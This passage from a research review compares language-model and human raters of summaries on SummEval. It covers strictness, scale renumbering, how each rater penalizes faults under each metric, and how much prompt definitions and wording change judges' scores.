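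Correcting for strictness and scale use reduced the language models' typical error against the human scores by only about a fifth. The error was 191 points before correction. Subtracting each model's average offset, estimated from 100 human-graded essays, reduced it to 160, and also stretching the scores reduced it to 154. The remaining error includes noise in the human grades and disagreement about which essays are better. Shifting or stretching all of a model's scores can't fix that disagreement.

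### Renumbering a five-point scale

A rater's scale use can change even when the definition stays the same. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small language models score SummEval on four scales: 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Each scale has five points, and the rest of the prompt was identical. If the language models treated the numbers simply as labels for five levels of quality, the choice of scale wouldn't matter. These are their Spearman correlations with human scores for coherence:

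| Language model | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

The score distributions changed too. On the scale from 2 to 6, Llama mostly gave a 4, while Qwen2.5 7B tended to give a 2, the lowest possible score. It also tended to give a 2 on the scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is the middle score, so its ratings seem to have depended on the number itself, regardless of the level of quality it stood for.

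This is direct evidence against inferring raters' internal definitions from their score distributions, as Haldar and Hockenmaier did. The language model, the summaries and the written definition of coherence all stayed the same, yet both the distribution and the agreement with humans changed. A constant shift in scores doesn't change correlations, so the renumbering must have done more than make the language models stricter. Agreement probably changed partly because a language model that gives nearly every summary the same score can't rank them.

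Fujinuma reduced the problem with contrastive decoding, which lowers the probability of answers that are also likely under a smaller model from the same family. For Qwen2.5 14B, this raised the correlation from 0.313 to 0.426 on the 2-to-6 scale but hardly changed it on the usual 1-to-5 scale. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the numbering.

### Groups of language-model judges

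Averaging several judges should cancel out differences in strictness if some are too strict and others too lenient. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested something more elaborate, in which two copies of a language model score a summary, read each other's scores and reasons, and revise their own over four rounds. In the main version, one copy had instructions to be strict and the other to be lenient. The results below are averages over six language models on 700 SummEval summaries:

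| Setup | Mean score | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 4.29 | |
| One judge | 3.94 | 0.458 |
| One strict judge | 3.67 | 0.447 |
| One lenient judge | 4.23 | 0.417 |
| Two neutral judges in discussion | 3.96 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges in discussion | 3.83 | 0.409 |

If the strict and lenient judges had influenced each other equally, their discussion should have ended near 3.95, halfway between their separate averages. It ended at 3.83, so the strict judge had more influence. Two neutral judges ended up almost where a single judge did, so discussion alone didn't lower the scores. Results were worse when judges shared only their reasons and not their scores, with a mean of 3.67 and a correlation of 0.368.

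On SummEval, the strict instructions lowered scores by 0.26 compared with the single judge's, and the lenient ones raised them by 0.29. Song and colleagues argue that the lenient instructions had only about a tenth of the effect of the strict ones, but they measured both effects from the human mean, which the lenient judge happened to come close to. On a set of Korean essays, the strict instructions did have a much bigger effect, lowering scores by 0.61 while the lenient ones raised them by 0.23. The SummEval comparison is also a little unfair, because the single judge's prompt already asked for a "strict and consistent evaluator".

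The strict instructions changed the scores much more than the ranking. The fall in correlation from 0.458 to 0.447 wasn't statistically significant, as we would expect if the judge had mostly become stricter. But the strict instructions also included rules about particular faults. For instance, the strict judge had to give a 1 for consistency if a summary contained any invented fact, while the lenient judge had to penalize only clear inventions. The two judges therefore differed partly in how they defined consistency.

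## What each kind of rater rewards and punishes under each metric

If raters define a metric differently, they should penalize different faults under it. Two raters may both notice a false date, but one may lower only the consistency score while the other lowers fluency too. To see such differences, we need to know how a rater's scores on the four metrics relate to each other and which faults lower each score.

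### Whether the experts hold four definitions

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, checked whether the SummEval experts' scores measure four different things. They used a multitrait-multimethod table, which psychologists introduced in 1959 for cases where several methods measure several qualities. Here the qualities are the four metrics and the methods are the three experts. This is the part of the table for two experts and two metrics:

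| | Coherence, expert 1 | Coherence, expert 2 | Relevance, expert 1 | Relevance, expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, expert 1 | (0.96) | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Coherence, expert 2 | | (0.98) | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Relevance, expert 1 | | | (0.92) | 0.79 |
| Relevance, expert 2 | | | | (0.98) |

The numbers in parentheses measure how stable an expert's average scores are from article to article. The other numbers are Kendall's tau between two sets of scores. Those scores must be averages for whole summarization systems, because the experts' agreement on the relevance of individual summaries was much lower than these values.

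If coherence and relevance are distinct, two experts' coherence scores should correlate more strongly than one expert's scores for coherence and relevance. Among the three experts, coherence scores correlate at 0.69 to 0.81, only slightly higher than the 0.65 to 0.71 between each expert's own coherence and relevance scores. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating the same quality under two names.

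A halo effect would also make one expert's scores for two metrics correlate, but it would be that expert's own overall impression. It shouldn't make expert 1's coherence scores correlate with expert 2's relevance scores. We can test this by averaging the correlations in the full table:

| Pair of metrics | Both scores from the same expert | Scores from different experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and relevance | 0.67 | 0.65 |
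| Fluency and relevance | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Consistency and fluency | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Consistency and relevance | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Coherence and consistency | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The two columns are almost the same, so there is no sign of a personal halo among the experts, though averaging over 100 articles could hide one that varied from summary to summary. Coherence and relevance overlap either because the experts shared an idea of what the two have in common or because the same systems were bad at both.

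Fluency looks at least as doubtful as coherence and relevance, although Xiao and colleagues single out only those two. Expert 1's fluency scores correlate at 0.53 and 0.63 with the other experts' fluency scores, but at 0.74 and 0.72 with their relevance scores. With only 17 systems, though, differences of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

Xiao and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which tests whether a few hidden qualities can account for the correlations among many scores. A model with four hidden qualities, one per metric, fitted the experts' individual ratings very well. But the hidden qualities for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86, while the next highest correlation, between consistency and fluency, was 0.68. Since the method removes noise, about three-quarters of the variation in what the experts meant by relevance was shared with what they meant by coherence (0.86²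 = 0.74). Xiao and colleagues don't report a model that merges the two, so one with three qualities might have fitted nearly as well.

Repetition may explain much of the overlap. Fabbri and colleagues correlated the experts' average scores for each system with simple properties of its summaries:

| Property of a system's summaries | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
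| Repeated two-word phrases | −0.38 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.46 |
| Three-word phrases not in the article | 0.03 | −0.57 | −0.35 | −0.13 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Systems that repeated themselves scored lower on both coherence and relevance. Only the definition of relevance mentions redundancy, but a summary that makes the same point twice also doesn't build from sentence to sentence, so an expert could reasonably penalize it under both metrics. The experts could therefore be applying four separate definitions, with repetition counting as a fault under two of them. Their coherence and relevance scores might correlate much less on summaries with little repetition.

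The experts also differed in strictness. Expert 3 gave about 9% of the summaries a 5 for coherence, while the other two gave a 5 to 34% and 38%, according to estimates from the factor analysis.

Older language models separated the metrics less well than the experts did. In the same kind of table for G-Eval, Xiao and colleagues found that the average correlation over the six pairs of metrics was 0.71 with GPT-4 and 0.73 with GPT-3.5, compared with 0.52 for the experts' combined scores. GPT-4's coherence scores correlated at 0.75 with the experts' scores for both fluency and relevance, but at only 0.65 with their coherence scores. This may not hold for every task or model. In essay grading, Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that newer models' halo was stronger than trained human graders'.

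### Finding the poor summaries

A high correlation between two metrics doesn't show which faults a rater noticed. Li and colleagues got more direct evidence by having each model write an analysis of a summary on one metric before rating it, using the longer definitions from the SummEval paper. They then compared the ratings with the experts', again counting 1 to 3 as unacceptable. They chose nine models, but Gemini Pro produced invalid ratings, which left eight.

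GPT-4's precision on unacceptable summaries is the share of the summaries it flagged that the experts also found unacceptable. Its recall is the share of the summaries the experts found unacceptable that it also flagged.

| Metric | Unacceptable to experts | Unacceptable to GPT-4 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 24.8% | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Consistency | 9.6% | 10.6% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
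| Fluency | 7.1% | 5.9% | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 33.1% | 0.44 | 0.69 |

On coherence, the experts found about 654 of the 1,600 summaries unacceptable. GPT-4 flagged about 397, and the experts agreed on roughly 314 of those. GPT-4's recall was low partly because it judged coherence more leniently than the experts did.

Strictness explains less on the other metrics. On relevance, GPT-4 missed 31% of the summaries that the experts flagged. If it had only been stricter than the experts, it would have flagged all of those and some more. On fluency, GPT-4 and the experts flagged about the same number of summaries, but the experts accepted nearly half of the ones GPT-4 flagged.

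F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are high. Li and colleagues' published F1 scores appear to average the result for unacceptable summaries with the result for acceptable ones:

| Rater | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
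| Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Crowd workers | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The crowd workers again barely beat chance, as flagging the same number of summaries at random would score 0.47 to 0.50. Some models scored low mostly because they rated strictly. Mixtral, for example, rated 85% of the summaries unacceptable for coherence.

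All these models are now old, and current ones may well do better. For fluency, Llama 3 70B rated 33.6% of the summaries unacceptable and Claude Sonnet only 1.9%, although both were given the same definition.

### The faults behind the disagreements

Li and colleagues read 1,156 cases to find out why the models and experts disagreed. In most of them, one of the three strongest models (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) disagreed with the experts, while the three models' average score agreed with them. In the rest, the crowd workers agreed with the experts and the models didn't. Because every case included a model that disagreed with the experts, we can't use these cases to estimate how often a model applied a metric as the experts did.

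The models often penalized a fault under the wrong metric. They lowered coherence scores for missing capitals, which the experts ignored. Li and colleagues put such cases at 11%, mostly from GPT-4. In another 8%, a model lowered a summary's coherence or fluency score because the summary contradicted its article. Claude penalized repetition under coherence and consistency but gave it little weight under relevance, the metric whose definition includes it.

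Length mattered too. GPT-4 gave low coherence scores to some very short summaries, which had around 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) when the average was 200, and it lowered relevance scores when summaries left out details. Llama did roughly the opposite on relevance, where its errors tended to involve summaries about 30 tokens longer than average. Cong and colleagues found a related pattern in newer open models. On relevance and coherence, their classifier tended to label heavily condensed summaries as easy for people to rate but hard for language models.

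The experts gave a summary about the footballer Andros Townsend 2, 1 and 2 for coherence, while GPT-4 gave it 4. The experts probably penalized its repetition. It says that Townsend came on with seven minutes left in a 0-0 draw, then that he came on in the 83rd minute of a 0-0 draw. In a similar case, GPT-4 noticed a repeated statement but praised it because it "reinforces the main point". Li and colleagues also blame GPT-4 and Llama for failing to notice when a summary, such as this one, copied the opening of its article. Copying is a less likely explanation for the experts' low scores, because the definition of coherence doesn't mention it and systems that copied longer passages didn't get lower coherence scores from the experts.

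Some of the models' supposed errors follow from the definition they were given. Under that definition, a fluent summary should have no capitalization errors. Llama gave one summary a 1 for fluency, partly for its missing capitals, while all three experts gave it a 5. On this point Llama followed the definition more closely than the experts, whose form didn't mention capitals, although Li and colleagues describe Llama as ignoring the definition. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that studies of language-model judges often replace SummEval's instructions with other definitions, so this problem isn't limited to one study.

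GPT-4 also penalized omissions, though its instructions didn't mention them. The experts, whose form asked for all the important points, were more forgiving when minor details were missing.

### Two disputed summaries

The first is a summary of a football story that scrambles nearly every fact. It begins "Real madrid beat chile 1-0 in el clasico on thursday", which makes a Spanish club beat a national team in a match between two Spanish clubs. According to the human-written reference, it was Brazil that beat Chile. The summary then claims that "dani alves and dani alves" scored the goals, and that two players joined "the club's sister rafaella". These are the scores for fluency:

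| Raters | Scores for fluency |
|---|---|
| Experts | 5, 5, 5 |
| Crowd workers | 4, 5, 4, 4 |
| GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Claude Sonnet | 1, 1, 1 |

GPT-4's criticisms covered the lowercase names, the false result and the repeated player. Llama's were almost entirely about factual errors. Claude's covered factual errors, poor grammar and awkward phrasing.

Every sentence is grammatical, so a 5 makes sense if fluency means grammar alone. The definition given to the models also covers capitalization, which would justify a lower score, though hardly a 1. It gives no reason to penalize the false result. The models may have judged these sentences badly written because they make no sense, but Llama even corrected the score of a match.

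Li and colleagues count this as a failure by the models. Yet they side with the models on another summary, which says twice that the football manager Pep Guardiola's underwear is "on show" and leaves it unclear who won by writing "Porto beat 5-0". The experts gave it 4, 4 and 5 for fluency, and all three models gave it a 1, again for reasons that included grammar and capitals. Li and colleagues may be right in both cases, because the second summary is more awkward, but whether a score counts as a mistake depends heavily on the reader's own idea of fluency.

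The second summary is about the cyclist Bradley Wiggins and his attempt to break a speed record. It includes the statement that he has "four gold, one silver and two bronze - at the 2016 rio olympics". It also has another cyclist, Luke Rowe, joining the attempt. These are the scores for consistency:

| Raters | Scores for consistency |
|---|---|
| Experts | 5, 5, 5 |
| Crowd workers | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
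| GPT-4 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 2 |

Li and colleagues again count the models as wrong, saying they punished redundancy and missing details. But neither fault appears in any of the three models' explanations. The objections in all three are that Wiggins hadn't won those medals at Rio and that the article doesn't describe Rowe as taking part in the record attempt. The reference confirms the first objection, since it describes the Rio games as a future event where Wiggins hoped to win his eighth medal.

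The models are right under any plausible definition of consistency, and the experts almost certainly overlooked the error. Their second round couldn't have caught it, because they only went back to summaries whose scores were far apart, and the scores agreed when all three experts missed an error.

### Adding faults to good summaries

Real summaries usually have several faults at once, and a model's explanation may not describe what lowered the score it gave. Adding one fault to a good text and comparing the scores before and after is more reliable.

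Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, made 18 altered versions of each of 1,000 texts, 400 of them summaries, and had GPT-3.5 score them on 11 criteria with detailed definitions. The table shows how many points the average score fell on a five-point scale. Faithfulness is close to SummEval's consistency, and informativeness corresponds to the part of relevance about covering the important points.

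| Added fault | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 2.52 |
| Wrong names or things | 1.97 | 1.91 | 2.57 | 1.77 |
| Repeated content | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| A missing sentence | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

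GPT-3.5 lowered its fluency score almost as much for a contradiction as for spelling mistakes. It did distinguish between the metrics a little, because contradictions lowered faithfulness the most and spelling mistakes lowered fluency the most. But putting the sentences in the wrong order, a textbook fault of coherence, hardly affected the coherence score.

Hu and colleagues also had 40 professional annotators compare altered and original versions of four texts. They thought that false facts should leave fluency and coherence unchanged, and that a change in sentence order should lower coherence. Like GPT-3.5, they overlooked repetition when judging fluency, even though the definition mentioned it. These annotators weren't SummEval's experts or crowd workers, and they compared versions of only four texts, but their judgments resemble the experts' in Li and colleagues' cases.

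GPT-4 detected more of the faults than GPT-3.5. Its overall quality score fell by 0.77 when a sentence was missing and by 1.93 when a sentence was negated, while GPT-3.5's fell by only 0.10 and 0.31. But grammar mistakes and contradictions affected even more unrelated metrics in GPT-4's scoring than in GPT-3.5's.

More recent work confirms that some judges weigh factual errors most heavily. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) added eight kinds of error to news summaries and tested two small models trained specifically as judges, Themis and Prometheus. Themis typically gave a 2 for swapped names or reversed meanings, a 4 for the wrong tense and a 3 for the other errors. Prometheus gave a 1 for swapped names and reversed meanings and a 4 for most other errors. Vasava and Jiang kept only the cases in which the error changed the score, so these scores reflect how severely the models treated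 an error, not how often they noticed it.

Vasava and Jiang also replaced the two judge models' internal signals at the changed words with those from the original summary, which moved the rating back toward its original value. The judges were therefore responding at least partly to the error itself, not just to a general impression of the summary.

### Faults by metric and rater

The table below brings this evidence together. "Yes" means that the fault tends to lower the score.

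| Metric | Fault | Experts | Crowd workers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Repetition | Yes | No evidence | Claude yes, GPT-4 not always |
| Coherence | False facts | No | No evidence | Yes |
| Coherence | Missing capitals | No | No evidence | Yes, mainly GPT-4 |
| Coherence | Wrong sentence order | No evidence | No evidence | Hardly, in GPT-3.5 |
| Consistency | False facts | Yes, but they miss some | Hardly, in one example | Yes, but they miss some |
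| Consistency | Missing details | No | No evidence | Yes, in Claude and Llama |
| Fluency | Spelling and grammar | Yes, but they miss some | No evidence | Yes, but Claude is lenient |
| Fluency | Missing capitals | No | No evidence | Yes |
| Fluency | False facts | No | No evidence | Yes |
| Fluency | Repetition | Yes, in one example | Perhaps, in one example | Hardly, in GPT-3.5 |
| Relevance | Repetition | Yes | No evidence | Hardly, in Claude |
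| Relevance | Missing information | Key points yes, details less | No evidence | Yes, mainly GPT-4 |

The crowd workers' column is nearly empty because their scores in Li and colleagues' cases are of little use. Many of those cases are in the collection because the crowd workers matched the experts, but the crowd workers accepted 77% of all summaries for fluency, so they would often have matched the experts by chance. The only entries come from the summaries of the guard's fall, and even those depend on the released scores belonging to the right summaries.

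The column for language models combines models that disagree. Claude and Llama treated grammar very differently, and GPT-4 penalized short summaries while Llama had trouble with long ones. If internal definitions exist, each model probably has its own.

### Mistakes or different definitions

Raters who share a definition could still produce many of these differences by making mistakes. The experts' scores for the Wiggins summary are the clearest example. The experts also accepted spelling errors in 5% of the fluency cases that Li and colleagues read, which doesn't mean they consider misspelled text fluent.

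Models make such mistakes too. Claude gave a summary of a study on antibiotics and childhood obesity a 5 for relevance, and praised it for reporting the link between the two. The summary doesn't report the link, and the experts all gave it a 3. Claude seems to have agreed with the experts about what mattered in the article but misread the summary.

Three simple tests would help to tell a mistake from a different definition:

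| Test | If it was a mistake | If the definition differs |
|---|---|---|
| The rater scores the summary again without seeing the first score | The score often changes | The score stays about the same |
| Someone points out the disputed fault | The rater corrects the score | The rater sees the fault but keeps the score |
| Researchers add the same fault to many good summaries | The effect is irregular | The same metric falls, or stays put, nearly every time |

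None of these tests is enough alone. A rater who can't detect a fault will miss it every time, just like a rater whose definition of the metric excludes it. A language model may lower its score simply because someone has criticized the summary, so researchers would need to point out some harmless features as well. SummEval's second round was only a rough version of the second test, because the experts also saw each other's scores.

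The third test also needs changes that shouldn't affect the score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on both kinds of change. At a setting where they scored 0.945 for ignoring superficial changes, they scored only 0.319 for responding to changes in the quality they were supposed to judge. They tended to notice when a claim became broader but largely missed when it became more definite. A judge can therefore be consistent because it overlooks a fault, so agreement between its repeated scores doesn't show that it has its own definition.

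Missing capitals are weak evidence that raters hold different internal definitions, because only the models' written instructions mentioned capitals. Written definitions also vary between studies. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) compares SummEval's definition of consistency with another that excludes personal and social statements. A model trained on both definitions might apply either one. Dai and colleagues also relay the point that bullet-point summaries get low coherence scores but may be adequate on a news website, so the experts' definition of coherence isn't the only sensible one.

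The best evidence for a real difference is that false facts lower language models' scores for fluency and coherence. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, occasional slips can't explain the effect, because it was large on average over 1,000 texts, contradicted the written definition, and was rejected by the human annotators. GPT-3.5 may have treated truth as part of good writing, or it may have interpreted fluency much as people do, but with factual errors still affecting its score.

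## What happens when the model is given a different definition

Haldar and Hockenmaier didn't test whether a model keeps its own definition of a metric when its instructions change, but other researchers have changed the prompt and measured the effect on the scores. If the scores follow the written definition, developers could close much of the gap between models and people by giving both the same instructions. If the scores hardly change, most of the gap must have another cause.

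Prompts can differ in their wording or in the definition they give. "Rate the coherence of this text" and "How coherent is the following text?" mean the same thing, so a good judge should give the same scores for both. Expanding a definition of fluency to include punctuation changes the task, so a good judge should then give lower scores to badly punctuated text.

### Prompts that share only the word "fluency"

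*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* compares the fluency prompts from three studies that tested models on SummEval with the form that the human raters used:

| Prompt | Definition of fluency | Scale | Summaries shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval's form | Individual sentences are well written and grammatical | 1 to 5 | Side by side |
| G-Eval | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure, with a description of each score | 1 to 3 | One at a time |
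| Second study | SummEval's wording, with "disfluency" as the label for the lowest score | 1 to 5 or 1 to 100 | One at a time |
| Third study | None | A choice between two summaries, or 1 to 10 | In pairs or one at a time |

G-Eval's scale gives the top score to a summary with "few or no errors", so one small error doesn't lower the score. An expert using SummEval's form could give the same summary a 4. Haldar and Hockenmaier's fluency prompt covers the same five things as G-Eval's, so this wording has spread beyond the study that introduced it.

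The third study's prompt asks which summary is more fluent "relative to the passage". This wording encourages the model to compare the summaries with the article, so a model that lowers its fluency score for a factual error may be following its instructions.

### Correcting G-Eval's prompt

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, noticed the mismatch when they compared G-Eval with other ways of prompting a judge. They replaced G-Eval's fluency prompt with the wording from SummEval's form and a scale of 1 to 5. When ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) had to write an analysis before scoring, its correlation with the human ratings was significantly higher with the new prompt (0.479) than with the old one. They don't give the figure for the old prompt, so we don't know how big the difference was.

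Their explanation is that a model tends to stick to the criteria in its prompt when it has to analyze a summary before scoring it, so the wrong criteria make its scores agree less with human scores. This is plausible, but the old prompt also used a three-point scale instead of a five-point one, which leaves less room to distinguish between summaries. Averaging 20 answers per summary, as Chiang and Lee did, partly compensates for this.

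For GPT-4, using the right definition seems to have made little difference. Chiang and Lee recalculated its fluency correlation from the answers that G-Eval's developers had released, which apparently came from the old prompt, and got 0.600. Hu and colleagues later used Chiang and Lee's prompts with a newer version of GPT-4 and got 0.617. The comparison is rough because the newer version wrote an analysis before scoring, while the older one gave only a score.

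The format of the answer made a much clearer difference. These are ChatGPT's Pearson correlations with the human ratings:

| What ChatGPT had to write | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Score only, with evaluation steps in the prompt | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
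| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

The correlation for coherence nearly doubled even though the definition of each metric is the same in every row. Researchers who change the definition and the answer format together could easily credit the wrong one for a change in correlation.

The evaluation steps for coherence are a partial exception, because they also ask about the article's key points, as Haldar and Hockenmaier's did. Adding them still raised the correlation with the human scores from 0.344 to 0.450, even though they moved the prompt further from the humans' instructions. The overlap between the experts' coherence and relevance scores could explain this. But the correlation also rose for consistency and relevance, where the steps mostly restate the definition, so having steps to follow may itself have helped.

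Chiang and Lee recommend giving models the same instructions as the human raters, but their own prompts match SummEval's form only for fluency. For the other three metrics, they kept G-Eval's prompts, which use the longer definitions from the SummEval paper.

### Five descriptions of the same criterion

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of definitions more systematically. For each of their 11 criteria, they wrote five descriptions with different amounts of detail. These are the ones for fluency:

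| Description | Content |
|---|---|
| Name only | Whether the text is fluent |
| Simplified | Sentences are grammatical and well written |
| Default | Also no repetition, normal English usage and clear meaning |
| Detailed | The default, plus a list of faults such as misspellings and wrong tenses |
| List | The default, plus a description of each score from 1 to 5 |

They then had GPT-3.5 score their original and damaged texts. Each of the 18 kinds of damage was meant to affect one quality and leave unrelated ones unchanged. The researchers used simple rules to produce four kinds, such as misspelled words and reordered sentences, and had GPT-4 produce the other 14 from examples they had written by hand.

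GPT-3.5 scored the texts almost the same way with all five descriptions. Hu and colleagues suggest that it relied mainly on the name of the criterion, which would have appeared often in its training data. But the descriptions had more effect for unfamiliar names such as "non-hallucination".

The human annotators responded much more to the descriptions. For each of the 198 combinations of damage and criterion, Hu and colleagues had decided in advance whether the damage should lower the score. The annotators' majority verdict matched this expectation in 76.8% of combinations when they had only a criterion's name, and in 94.4% when they had the detailed description. Each annotator saw only one description per criterion, so they couldn't carry over what they had learned from another. But the expectations came from the same system of definitions as the descriptions, so more detail naturally helped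 the annotators give the expected answer.

This doesn't prove that the model ignored its definitions, because the five descriptions were supposed to mean nearly the same thing. A model that already understood "fluency" as Hu and colleagues did would also give the same scores every time. Better evidence comes from cases where the scores conflict with the definition. The table below shows how many points GPT-3.5's average scores fell with the detailed descriptions:

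| Damage | Grammaticality | Simplicity | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Invented details that don't contradict the source | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 2.17 |

In one example, Brian advises a friend that other tablets are better than Apple's, but the damaged summary has him call Apple the best brand. That sentence is grammatical, and GPT-3.5 was given a definition of grammaticality that covered grammar "regardless of its content and meaning". Yet contradictions of this kind lowered the grammaticality scores it gave by an average of 2.78 points.

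Contradicting the source lowered GPT-3.5's scores even on criteria that had nothing to do with the source. Invented details are also factual errors, but they hardly affected grammaticality scores, so the model wasn't lowering every score whenever a summary departed from its source.

Hu and colleagues also removed the criterion's definition, its name or both. With both removed, bad grammar and contradictions still strongly affected the model's scores. This suggests that the model applied a default standard of quality on top of whatever criterion it received. The same default seems to affect every metric, so it differs somewhat from an internal definition of each one. More detailed definitions did make the scores for different criteria less alike, so the prompt's wording had some influence.

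Telling the model to use only the stated criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. Hu and colleagues also had it list the faults before scoring, check its evaluation against the criterion, or read the definitions of the other criteria, but none worked reliably. On SummEval, they showed GPT-3.5 examples with human scores, which could have conveyed what the experts rewarded without the need for a definition. Its average correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.515 without examples to 0.487 with five and 0.372 with one.

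Hu and colleagues came closest to changing a definition's meaning. They used descriptions of criteria from earlier papers, and some of these descriptions mixed two criteria, such as fluency and grammaticality. The descriptions changed how human annotators judged the related faults, and they also changed the models' scores, but less.

### Rewording coherence without redefining it

More recent studies have tested whether scores change when only the wording does. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, had 25 models score 250 SummEval summaries for coherence. Each model scored a summary with two differently worded prompts, and did so twice for each prompt. The repeats show how often a score changes for no reason at all, so any extra changes must come from the wording. These are the results for some of the models:

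| Model | Same score when the prompt was repeated | Same score when it was reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.2% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% |
| Mistral Medium | 97.8% | 89.2% |

Among the 19 models that repeated their scores at least 90% of the time, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points. The drop was 27.2 points for Qwen3-32B, which Haldar and Hockenmaier also used.

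Most of these changes were only one point on the scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues looked only at whether a score was at least 4, the average loss fell to 7.4 points. They can't tell whether some wordings make models stricter, because each pair of wordings came with a different set of summaries.

The prompts name coherence and label the ends of the scale, but they don't define coherence or include the article, so the models had to use their own definition. None matched the experts well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, matching the experts' rounded average for 45.2% of the summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched 34.8%.

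Changing the wording changed that model's score for about 17% of the summaries, whereas its scores differed from the experts' on about 55%. Some of that 55% comes from noise in the experts' scores and from differences in strictness, but the choice between equivalent wordings can't account for most of it.

A prompt's meaning is easy to change by accident. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its prompts for a different task reversed the meaning of "yes", so a model that answered both versions correctly seemed inconsistent. They have since checked that the prompts in each pair use the same answers in the same direction, but nobody outside the team has confirmed that the pairs mean the same thing.

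### Individual scores and overall agreement

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five prompt wordings per task with five models. Most of the tasks involved conversations or answers to questions. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of scores. Kappa was 0.89 when a model ran the same prompt five times, but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. Ten people who rated conversational answers with the reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80.

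Some of these rewordings may have changed the task slightly. One prompt uses the word "understandable" and another uses "clear and easy to comprehend", so a response that is intelligible but difficult would meet only the first criterion. Other annotators rated how closely the tasks in pairs of prompts matched, and the average was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for small differences in meaning.

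For SummEval, Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four language models using each of the five wordings. Positions in the ranking changed in 40% of comparisons between wordings. Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.64, so about 82% of model pairs kept the same order. The paper doesn't report coherence separately. With only four models, a small difference between two similar ones can easily change the ranking.

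On the three datasets for which they had human ratings, the choice of wording barely affected the overall agreement between models and people:

| Dataset | Correlation with original prompt | With best of five wordings | With average of five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

A new wording raises some of the model's scores and lowers others, so it can change many individual scores without changing how closely they match people's scores overall. Rewording acts like noise in this respect, so averaging over several wordings helps.

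We can use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how much averaging over wordings could help. On Topical-Chat, the rise in correlation from 0.47 to 0.55 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.66 for a single wording. Averaging over any number of wordings would then raise the correlation to at most 0.47 / √0.66 = 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.59 for Upheld and 0.56 for LLM-Arena. These estimates are rough, and noise in the human ratings also lowers the correlations, but most of the gap between the correlations and 1 would remain even if wording had no effect.

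### When people and models read the same words

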